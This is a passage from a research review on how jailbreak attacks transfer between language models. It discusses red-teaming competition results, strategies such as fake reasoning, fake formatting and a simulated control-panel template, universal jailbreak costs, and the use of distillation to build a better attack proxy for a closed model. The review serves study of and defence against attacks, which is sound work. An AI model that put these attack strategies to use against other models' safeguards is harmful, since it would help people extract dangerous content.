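| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler strategies. They may be right, but two kinds of weakness aren't needed to explain the results, because the Rasch example produces the same lopsided table with attacks that differ only in difficulty.

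Transfer rates in the Arena also need to be compared with how often attacks work again on their original model, because attacks often failed on a model they had already broken. The Claude and GPT models broke again on at least half of the attacks that had broken them before, roughly as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL. If an attack works only half the time on its original model, a transfer rate of 50% means it works equally well on the other model. Comparing that rate with 100% would make the two models look more different than they are.

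#### Strategies

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to help identify 27 strategies in the Arena's attacks. Fake reasoning, which imitates the model's train of thought, was the most successful, working in 4.3% of attempts. Appeals to emotion were the least successful, at 1.6%. But 24 of the 27 strategies had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, a narrow range compared with the 17-fold difference between the most and least robust models. The average attempt combined about four strategies, which blurs the differences between their success rates.

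Fake reasoning was among the top three strategies for the Claude models, the GPT models and the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). Fake formatting, which imitates the markers between parts of a conversation, also ranked highly for Claude and GPT. The open-weight models were more vulnerable to other strategies that did not rank near the top overall. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a hint that families have their own weak points. The evidence is weak because the strategies' overall rates were so close that a few productive participants could change which three ranked highest.

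#### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models added for the reruns, broke on 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model because 344 of the 2,679 attacks were included for having broken Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas no one had searched for attacks on Gemini 3 Pro.

This can explain only part of the gap. Even if all 344 had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the remaining attacks would have succeeded against it about 37% of the time, more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model was therefore better at resisting attacks developed against other models.

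#### Who attacked what

Dziemian and colleagues list several selection effects. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. Although the models' names were hidden, participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may inflate transfer rates. The rerun set contains far more attacks developed on vulnerable models than on robust ones, and each attack ran only once per model. However, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates.

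Reuse of attacks between models matters most for fingerprinting, because it can make shared weaknesses look more important than they would in a broader search. If participants try the same few ideas on every model, they will collect many attacks that work widely and few that suit a single model.

### Universal attacks

People call an attack "universal" if it works on many models, or if it works for many harmful requests on a single model. Only the first kind shows that models share a weakness.

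To look for universal attacks in the first sense, Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful Arena attacks with nearly the same wording and kept the five groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks that presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Together, these attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models, though any single version may not have broken all nine. The other groups covered between three and eight scenarios each.

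Each of the four groups with the widest coverage came from a single participant, while nine people contributed to the fifth. The simulation template shows that several models shared a weakness, but it is prominent partly because one person persisted with it. With different participants, another template might have looked dominant.

Gray Swan's earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), tested a single template more directly. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times. One template, with only the harmful task changed, worked for 58% of the tested behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It worked for 33% on Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from two other developers.

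The organizers also reran 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Models broke on 20 to 60% of behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most broke on nearly all behaviours with 10 to 100 attacks each. As in the Arena, attacks that had broken robust models transferred best, and less robust models were vulnerable to attacks from almost any source. In the competition, models from the same developer also had similar vulnerabilities, which a single scale of difficulty would not produce.

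Part of the shared difficulty came from how the attack reached the model. In the 2025 competition, attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

Xu and colleagues argue that attacks based on human strategies, such as persuasion or disguising the request, work on models from different developers because they exploit a general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions. They contrast these with attacks on flaws that vary by model, such as poor handling of some languages. The distinction is plausible but doesn't predict results reliably. They count ReNeLLM as a human-strategy attack, yet in their tests it succeeded about three times as often on Claude 3.7 Sonnet as on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

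The second meaning of "universal" is common in tests of dangerous knowledge. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes a universal jailbreak as a method that lets a user consistently get accurate harmful information over many requests. Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has broken every frontier model it has tried, although doing so has become much harder. All those models therefore have some weakness, but not necessarily the same one.

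### How far apart the levels are

The research nonprofit FAR.AI uses the second meaning in its July 2026 leaderboard, which measures a model's level in dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It then calculated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

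Finding an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the $58 for Grok 4.5.

These costs apply to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools without much skill. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also tested each model together with its developer's other safeguards, which can include input and output filters. Gray Swan asked developers to switch such filters off for the Arena, so its results better reflect the models themselves.

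Newer models still differ in how vulnerable they are. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. If both models faced the same attacks, this fourfold gap alone would make successful attacks on Astra transfer to Neon about four times as often as successful attacks on Neon transfer to Astra.

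Researchers disagree about how closely a model's level follows its general capability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. For each target, the success rate followed a logistic function of the gap between the attacker's capability and the target's, as measured by a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This resembles the Rasch formula, with the attacker's capability determining how hard the attack is to resist. Three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B were much more robust than their capability suggested.

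The two Gray Swan competitions found only a weak link between a model's capability and how often attacks on it succeed. In the Arena, the correlation was −0.31, which with 13 models could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. These results may differ from those of Panfilov and colleagues because of the type of attacker. A language model may struggle to attack a more capable one, while a skilled person can look for gaps in the target's training. Panfilov and colleagues also used only the most successful of four attacks for each pairing, so their curves show how vulnerable each target is overall, but not whether different targets are vulnerable to different attacks.

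### What one number leaves unexplained

A single weakness score per model helps predict how often attacks will succeed on average, and Helm and colleagues found it a strong baseline for new models. It works less well as a full description of a model's vulnerabilities. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the Rasch formula on eight safety benchmarks with results from up to 192 models, and statistical tests rejected the formula on all eight.

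The formula failed because some questions separate safe from unsafe models much more sharply than others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore preferred a formula that also gives each question a discrimination, a number that sets how steep its curve is. For attacks, it would be:

**success probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(discrimination × (weakness − difficulty)))**

With this formula, the ranking of attacks can differ between models. For example, if two attacks have difficulty 0 but discriminations of 3 and 0.5, the first succeeds 99.8% of the time on a model with weakness 2 and the second 73%. On a model with weakness −2, the first succeeds 0.2% of the time and the second 27%. The order reverses, but each model still has only one number, so two models with the same weakness would have identical profiles. Rejecting the Rasch formula is therefore not enough to show that fingerprints exist.

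Better evidence comes from comparing several scores for each model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored models separately on each benchmark and asked how many underlying factors could account for the differences between models. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness.

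The benchmarks cover more than resistance to attacks, so the 47% does not measure how much of a vulnerability profile is shared. The third factor may partly reflect the scoring method, because it rests mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that judge responses by matching phrases.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared earlier, had nearly the same level of vulnerability to jailbreaks but very different profiles. This is the clearest evidence for jailbreaks that one number per model is not enough, because no formula that uses only one can produce this result, whatever discrimination it gives each attack.

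The web-agent results contain a smaller discrepancy. Overall, attacks succeeded 30% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But of the 80 attacks that broke GPT-5, 72 also broke Claude and 63 broke Gemini. If the models shared one order of difficulty, more of these attacks should have broken Gemini than Claude. The nine-attack difference could be partly luck, but the models also differed in the kind of persuasion that worked best. Appeals to authority most often broke DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, while Gemini was most vulnerable to offers that called for something in return.

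In the Arena, the exceptions concerned the type of task. Overall, attacks succeeded more often when the agent called software tools (4.8%) than when it operated a computer through screenshots (3.1%). Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded less often with tools (8.9%) than with computer use (16.2%).

The reruns also suggest that some attacks work especially well on the model they were written for. Under the Rasch formula, the weakest models should break most often on any set of attacks, including those developed against a strong model. In the 2025 competition, however, attacks generally did best on their original model. The Arena's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 are further evidence. Based on how often the whole set of attacks broke each model, an attack with a 50% chance of breaking Opus should break Qwen3 VL about 98% of the time. Opus broke again on at least half of the attacks developed against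 it, but no other model broke on more than 81% of them. These numbers aren't proof, because a mixture of very reliable attacks and lucky successes could also produce them.

Even closely related models differ in their vulnerabilities. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), persuasion worked almost as well as the best automated search against Fable 5.1 but hardly ever worked against Fable 5. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) links how well jailbreaks transfer between two models to how similarly the models represent text internally, which a weakness score does not measure.

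## Model families and similar internal representations

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 reacted very differently to persuasion, so two models from one developer can have different vulnerability profiles. Models from the same developer could still be more alike than models from different developers. Some researchers have tested this by comparing the profiles of models with the same family name. Others have measured how similarly two models represent text internally and checked whether attacks transfer better between similar models.

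### Profiles within a family

In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking*, Nihal, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models under attacks that build up over several turns. The attacking model, Vicuna-13B, held conversations of up to four turns with each target, using five types of conversation: learning about a technical subject, sharing a personal experience, exploring a hypothetical scenario, seeking information and solving a problem. The 300 harmful requests covered ten categories of harm, with 30 in each. The attack was adaptive, and each model's profile consists of average rates for whole types of conversation.

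Nihal and colleagues report that models from the same family had similar vulnerability profiles. The three Gemini models had nearly identical profiles for disinformation, privacy and sexual content, and the two GPT models' profiles correlated at around 0.9. Llama 2 7B and 13B were also alike, but an 8B Llama 3 model was more vulnerable than either. In Gray Swan's 2025 competition, models from the same developer also had similar weaknesses.

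The correlation of 0.9 within families is hard to interpret. Nihal and colleagues give it for Gemini in their introduction and for GPT in their results. They say it holds for most combinations of conversation type and harm category, but each combination has only one rate per model, and a correlation needs several. They also give no comparable figure for models from different developers, so the 0.9 could mostly reflect attacks and requests that succeed easily on every model.

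The most successful type of conversation for each model gives a rough check:

| Model | Most successful type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Information seeking | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Information seeking | 73.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Problem solving | 70.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Hypothetical | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Technical | 71.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Hypothetical | 66.3% |
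| Llama 2 13B | Hypothetical | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hypothetical | 76.2% |

These families contain seven pairs of related models, and in four of them the same type worked best on both models. That is true of only eight of the other 59 pairs in the study. This supports family resemblance for GPT and Llama, but no two Gemini models match. The table also suggests that Llama 3 differs from Llama 2 more in overall vulnerability than in which types work best, since hypothetical scenarios were the most successful type on both.

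More seriously, a single model's profile can change with the requests. On a harder set of 50 requests, Gemini 2.0 Flash was most vulnerable to personal experience (58%) and least vulnerable to technical and information-seeking conversations (42% each). On the full 300 requests, it was most vulnerable to technical conversations. Each rate from 50 requests has a typical error of about 7 points, so chance may explain much of the reversal. But if five rates can change order this easily, they are weak evidence that two models have the same fingerprint.

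### Similar profiles from different developers

MMJailBench, the 2026 test of models that take images as well as text, allows a more precise comparison. Its 16 models include three from the Qwen family and two from the GLM family. Wang and colleagues publish attack success rates for each model in nine domains of harm, such as cyber abuse and economic harm, with each rate based on more than 1,000 responses. These rates show which kinds of harmful request each model tends to fulfil, not which attack styles work on it.

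The table below gives correlations calculated from the published rates. The right-hand column uses only the interaction term from the full table of 16 models.

| Pair | Raw correlation | Interaction only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.91 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.49 | −0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.45 | −0.66 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B and GLM-4.6V | 0.80 | 0.37 |
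| GLM-4.1V-9B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The two Qwen3 models have similar profiles, but the similarity disappears once the shared difficulty is removed. The most similar pair by far, GLM-4.1V-9B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, comes from two different developers. Given their overall levels, both gave in more often than expected to requests about violence and illegal goods, and less often than expected to requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Two other small open-weight models, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and InternVL3-8B, also resemble Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with interaction correlations of 0.92 and 0.88. These correlations are rough because they are based on only nine domains, and some would change on another scale. Even so, the family name was a poor guide to which models had similar profiles in this test.

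The Qwen models also differed in how much the framing of a request affected attack success. Changing the framing moved the success rate by 90.8 percentage points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 42.6 points on Qwen3-VL-Plus. Their average success rates, 59% and 62%, are too close to explain this difference.

In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Deng and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses inside three open models from different developers: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. They activated each feature while the model read 5,000 harmful requests and measured how much this lowered an internal score for refusal. Then they turned the most effective features into scenarios, contexts an attacker can put around a request.

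To see what the features had in common, Peng and colleagues checked which kinds of text activated them most. For Ministral, code from GitHub was the leading source for 96 of the top 100 scenarios. For Qwen, ordinary web text was the leading source for 86. Llama's scenarios came from a wider mix of web pages, code and academic writing. The strongest single feature lowered the refusal score by about 30% in Llama and Ministral, but by only about 2% in Qwen. Peng and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each family, which may account for part of the contrast.

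The researchers also added the scenarios to two existing attacks on GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Success rates rose in 13 of 18 comparisons, but the benefit depended on which open model the scenarios came from. One attack on GPT-5 succeeded 21.5% of the time on its own, 49% with scenarios from Ministral and 10% with scenarios from Qwen. On Claude Haiku 4.5, scenarios from Llama worked best. These results show that models from several developers can share a weakness that others lack. The study used only one model per family, so it can't show whether another Qwen model would share Qwen's weaknesses.

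### What a family name covers

Nihal and colleagues attribute family resemblance to shared architecture and training methods. They can't identify the cause from their data, because models with the same family name usually share many things, which may include pretraining data, a tokenizer (which splits text into pieces), an architecture and a safety training method. Developers also often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one in the same family.

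Some causes of a shared profile lie outside the model. Nihal and colleagues had access only to the text each system returned. If a provider uses one filter for all its models, they will all appear to resist whatever the filter catches. Ability also matters, because a model that can't read a cipher will seem to resist encoded attacks. Two small models may therefore share this apparent strength for reasons unrelated to safety training.

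A model family can also keep its name when its data and training method change completely, and models with different names can have much in common. To find a cause, researchers need to vary one ingredient while holding the others fixed. Chang and colleagues' comparison of separate training runs shows that models can share a dataset and recipe and still have different profiles.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) studied 16 models that each combine a ready-made language model with a ready-made image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers. They optimized text attacks on two of the combined models at a time and tried them on the other 14, with success rates ranging from 0 to 100%. Attacks seemed to transfer better to models with the same language model, while a shared image encoder made little or no visible difference. The attacks used no images,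 so the encoder played no part in the test, but the result suggests that much of the shared weakness to text attacks comes from the language model.

### Measuring similar representations

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called its representation, which changes from layer to layer. Angell and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks exploit flaws in these representations. If so, jailbreaks should transfer between models that represent text similarly, even if they belong to different families.

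The study used 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters: seven from the Llama family, seven from Gemma and six from Qwen. The jailbreak prompts combined 33 attack strategies with 313 harmful requests. The study measured similarity on 10,000 harmless instructions, so that refusal would not affect the result.

They could not compare the numbers directly, because models have representations of different lengths and nothing makes the same position mean the same thing in two models. Instead, they compared which instructions each model places close together. For each instruction, they took the representation of its last token from a layer 80% of the way through the model and found the 100 other instructions with the nearest representations. Each instruction therefore has 100 links to its neighbours, and the similarity of two models is the share of links that they have in common:

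**similarity = links present in both models / links present in at least one model**

The similarity is |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|, where G₁ and G₂ are the two sets of links. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every instruction, they share 50 of 150 distinct links per instruction, and the similarity is 0.33. Random neighbours would give about 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely found a value above 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 shared neighbours.

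They then used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted whether it would break another (the target). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that broke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly. Some prompts work on most models, which pushes AUROC above 0.5 even for unrelated models, so the important question is whether AUROC is higher when the two models are more similar.

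Transfer increased with similarity, though unevenly. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer. Among less similar pairs, transfer was sometimes weak and sometimes strong. High similarity therefore seems to be sufficient for good transfer but not necessary.

The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with size. Only six of their models are that large, and three of these are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, so the trend depends heavily on a few related models. In the whole study, 57 of the 190 pairs are of models from the same family. If these are also among the most similar pairs, the relationship may be due to something other than similarity that models in a family share.

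### Training one model on another's harmless answers

Angell and colleagues addressed this problem by directly changing how similar two models were. They used distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. In each of three experiments, the student and teacher came from different families. The researchers trained the students on the teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Because such training can weaken a model's safeguards, they mixed in 5,120 refusals that the student itself had generated. The training data included none of the teachers' responses to harmful requests.

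With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 out of 100 neighbours to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. Most of the increase came early in training.

Prompts that were strong against the student also transferred better to the teacher after distillation than before, at every threshold for strength that Angell and colleagues tried. This held for both the fixed set of 10,329 prompts and new attacks optimized on the student. An attacker could therefore make a better stand-in for a closed model by asking it only harmless questions. Angell and colleagues conclude that safety training can't fully prevent this and recommend adding separate filters outside the model.

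Distillation within a family, such as from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to one with 3 billion, barely changed how similar the two models' internal representations were. Angell and colleagues suggest that the models were already about as similar as their capacities allowed, because developers often train a small model on a larger one's outputs or train both on the same data. This is some of the best evidence about why related models might share weaknesses, but it concerns their representations and not their vulnerability profiles.

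Architecture and pretraining cannot explain the improved transfer, since neither changed. It is less clear whether the student acquired the teacher's particular weaknesses. The extra refusals may have made the student harder to break, and attacks that break robust models tend to transfer better to any model, including the teacher. Testing the same attacks on an unrelated third model would help separate these explanations, because transfer should improve more to the teacher than to the third model only if the student acquired the teacher's particular weaknesses.

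The 2026 version of the study, retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, keeps both predictors and attributes transfer to shared representations rather than incidental flaws in safety training. But transfer was also strong between some pairs of models with low similarity, which suggests that shared representations can't be the whole explanation.

### Why optimized text often fails on other models

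Some attacks add a suffix to a harmful request, usually a string of apparent nonsense that a program has optimized against one model. Angell and colleagues cite evidence that these strings transfer inconsistently to other models, especially those with extensive safety training. That evidence includes *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), in which Meade, Patel and Reddy challenged the impression that such strings were nearly universal. Early reports had created that impression by showing that the strings also broke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

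A suffix may transfer poorly because the search fits it too closely to its source model. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin et al., 2025) argues that optimized strings work because of details in the source model's parameters that other models don't share. A persuasive argument or a fictional scenario depends less on such details because most models can interpret its meaning.

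Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured what successful suffixes do inside a model. On each of four models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. They also calculated each model's refusal direction, which is the average internal activity on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Earlier research had shown that adding this difference to a model's activity increases refusals and subtracting it reduces them.

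Suffixes that moved the activity further from refusal were much more likely to work on a new request. With the other measured factors held fixed, a shift one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B and by 20 to 40 on the other three models. The new request's similarity in meaning to the original mattered far less. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity multiplied the odds by less than 2 on every model.

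This association partly reflects the success itself, because a model that is about to comply will show less activity along its refusal direction. Ball and colleagues therefore also reworded the requests to change how strongly they activated that direction. Jailbreaks were less successful on wordings that activated it more, as expected, but the correlations with success were only −0.08 on Qwen 2.5 3B and −0.18 on Llama 3.2 1B.

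Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on one model. Ball and colleagues analysed transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Llama worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama, a difference that Llama's greater robustness alone would produce. A larger shift away from refusal again predicted success on Qwen. Too few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama for the analysis to find anything.

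Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that they could use an internal direction taken from one class of jailbreaks to make quite different classes less effective. Many attack styles may therefore work on a model in the same way, by making a request seem less harmful. Two models could share this weakness and still have different profiles, because a given style may affect one strongly and the other hardly at all.

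### Attacks on text and attacks on representations

The clearest early failure of transfer involved image jailbreaks. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimized images to jailbreak models that accept both images and text. They tested more than 40 such models and found it very hard to make an image that worked broadly on models it had not been optimized for. Transfer partly succeeded only between models that had started from identical parameters, when one had been trained on extra data or for longer on the same data. Even between these models, it failed when one had been trained in a single stage and the other in two.

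Gupta and colleagues explain the contrast with text by distinguishing attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations. Their argument starts with a simplified model whose output is

**f(x) = w · φ(x)**

Here φ(x) is the representation of the input x, and w is a list of weights that turns it into an output. A second model can have rotated representations, with its weights rotated to match, and still compute exactly the same outputs. An attack that changes x has the same effect on both models because both compute the same function f.

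An attack that adds a fixed change δ to the representation behaves differently. It changes the first model's output by w · δ and the rotated model's by w · Qδ, where Q stands for the rotation. If δ is the most damaging change of its size for the first model, the effect on the other is smaller by a factor equal to the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the average size of this factor is about

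**√(2 / (πH))**

With 4,096 dimensions, which is common for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is 1.2%, and the small effect goes in the wrong direction half the time.

The proof assumes that two models have identical outputs, which is never true of real models. The theory explains why text attacks can transfer, but it doesn't imply that they always will. Even a text attack may fail to transfer, because two developers can train their models to refuse different things.

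Experiments by Gupta and colleagues supported the distinction. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. When tried on other classifiers, attacks on the input images worked almost as well as on the classifier they were optimized on, while attacks on internal layers worked much less well. For language models, the researchers optimized strings of numbers that were fed directly into the model in place of words. These rarely had any effect on independently developed models, but they were also unreliable on the model they were optimized on, so the failures are only limited evidence that such attacks don't transfer.

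The same kind of attack transferred consistently among 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, saved at different points in three fine-tuning runs. Their representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means the same direction), compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

This is a stricter kind of similarity than the one Angell and colleagues measured. Rotating all of a model's representations leaves the distances between them unchanged, so every instruction keeps the same neighbours. Two models can therefore score 1 on neighbour overlap and close to 0 on cosine similarity. Text attacks could then transfer well between them, while attacks on representations would fail. So the two studies are compatible, although one finds that similar representations help text attacks transfer and the other finds that text attacks can transfer without matching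 representations.

Text enters these models as discrete tokens, but images enter as numbers produced by an image encoder and then a projector, so image attacks count as attacks on representations. The projector converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, and each combined model has its own projector. When Gupta and colleagues compared models right after this step, no two had similar representations of the same pictures. Models built on the same language model became similar again by the last layer. Attacks optimized on the representation just after the projector did transfer, which suggests that the projector is the obstacle to transfer.

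This account fits the exceptions that Schaeffer and colleagues found. Models that start from identical parameters and receive much the same training probably keep similar projectors, while a change in the training stages could make the projectors diverge. The account covers only models with a separate projector, not those that process images and text together from the start.

A later version of the work by Gupta and colleagues, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls the alignment of internal representations the deciding mechanism for attack transfer. The 2025 version claims more cautiously that alignment is one sufficient condition for transfer and that there may be others. The experiments described there support the cautious claim better, since they show transfer where representations align but don't rule out other routes.

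## Separate training runs on the same data

In an October 2026 experiment, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model pretrained again on the same data, with the same safety training, is vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. This isolates the pretraining run from the other things that models in a family can share.

Their base models come from DataDecide, a public collection of models that the research institute Ai2 trained on 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a pretraining corpus, including the choice of which sources to mix and how to filter them. For each recipe, the collection has three models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The three differ only in their pretraining seed, a number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

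Chang and colleagues post-trained each of these 75 base models twice with Tülu 3, a public method. The models first learned to imitate good answers, including refusals, and then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The two runs differed only in the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for a total of about 9.6 million responses. A judge model, WildGuard, marked each response as a refusal or not. A model's profile is its non-refusal rate on each prompt.

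Two models built on the same run (twins) had nearly identical profiles, with an average correlation of 0.984 after correcting for sampling noise. The average was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same recipe and 0.779 for models from different recipes. Changing the run lowered the average correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The least similar twins (0.966) were far more alike than the most similar pair from separate runs on one recipe (0.857).

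The order was the same in all 25 recipes. It contradicted Chang and colleagues' preregistered prediction that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run.

The results for one recipe came close to that prediction. It kept only the 3% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest, and its models correlated at just 0.647 with those from other recipes. For this recipe, changing the data lowered the correlation by 0.146, almost as much as the 0.179 from changing the run, so unusual data can evidently affect the fingerprint too.

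### Removing the difficulty that all models share

Much of the 0.779 correlation between models with different data comes from prompts that are easy or hard for every model to refuse. This shared difficulty also makes the effect of the run look smaller than it is. If half of the variation in every profile were shared difficulty and the other half were peculiar to the run, unrelated models would correlate at 0.5 and twins at 1. Removing the shared half would lower the correlation between unrelated models to 0 and leave twins at 1, doubling the gap.

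For the 1,212 prompts that combine a template with a request, Chang and colleagues removed the shared part by subtracting each model's estimates for the template and the request. The correlation for separate runs on one recipe fell to 0.421, while the correlation for twins stayed at 0.946. The gap grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

Even then, the same combinations of template and request tended to work unusually well on both twins. Some combinations also work better than expected on many models, since there was agreement between models from different recipes, though only at 0.365.

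### Data and the level of vulnerability

The recipe seems to matter more for how often a model breaks than for which prompts break it. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates, the run for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. A model's average rate can rise while the same prompts remain the most likely to break it.

The evidence on level is much weaker, though. The 95% interval for the recipe's share of the variance is 12% to 70%. When a second judge, Qwen3Guard, labelled the responses, the recipe's share dropped to 23% and the run's rose to 49%. On harmless prompts, where a refusal is a mistake, the run explained 72% of the variance and the recipe only 12%.

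Recipes also differed little in level, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. A single model's average typically differed from its recipe's true average by about as much, so comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. With three runs per recipe, the typical error fell to 2 points.

### Training again from the same seed

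Twins share a pretraining seed as well as a run, so the seed alone might have determined their weaknesses. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with the same seed, starting weights and data order. Models built on the original and the two new runs correlated at 0.844 on average across the three pairs of runs. For the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for twins.

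Repeating the seed therefore reduced the distance to a twin by only about 18%. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding, and training amplifies the differences. In a short test with identical seeds, more than 90 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed after one training step. After a full rerun with the same seed, the weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

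The seed may explain little of even the small advantage of 0.030. The first rerun correlated at 0.839 with the run it repeated and at 0.828 with the two runs with other seeds. On harmless prompts, models with the same seed were less alike (0.819) than models with different seeds (0.851).

Two further runs separated the parts of the seed. One used the first base model's starting weights with the second's data order, and the other did the reverse. Models that shared only the starting weights or only the data order correlated at 0.822, and models that shared neither correlated at 0.823. A change of hardware doesn't explain the low similarity either. The two same-seed reruns, both trained on the researchers' own machines, correlated at 0.851 with each other, barely more than the first rerun did with the original.

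These comparisons rest on a handful of runs from one recipe, so they could miss a small effect of the seed. But they leave little doubt that the fingerprint comes mainly from the course a particular run happened to take. A developer who retrains a model from the same code, data and seed can expect some of its weaknesses to change.

### Checking the judge

WildGuard often misclassified refusals as compliance. The researchers labelled 400 responses from across the 150 models by hand and classified about 30% as non-refusals, while WildGuard classified 55% that way. It flagged nearly all the actual non-refusals, but about half of the responses it flagged were refusals. Adjusting for this lowered the models' mean vulnerability from 0.528 to 0.278.

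The adjustment barely affected the gap between twins and separate runs, which fell from 0.173 to 0.168. This is not strong reassurance, because the adjustment multiplied all rates from the same source of prompts by one factor, so it could not correct errors on individual prompts. These errors are the greater risk here, since twins often write nearly the same response.

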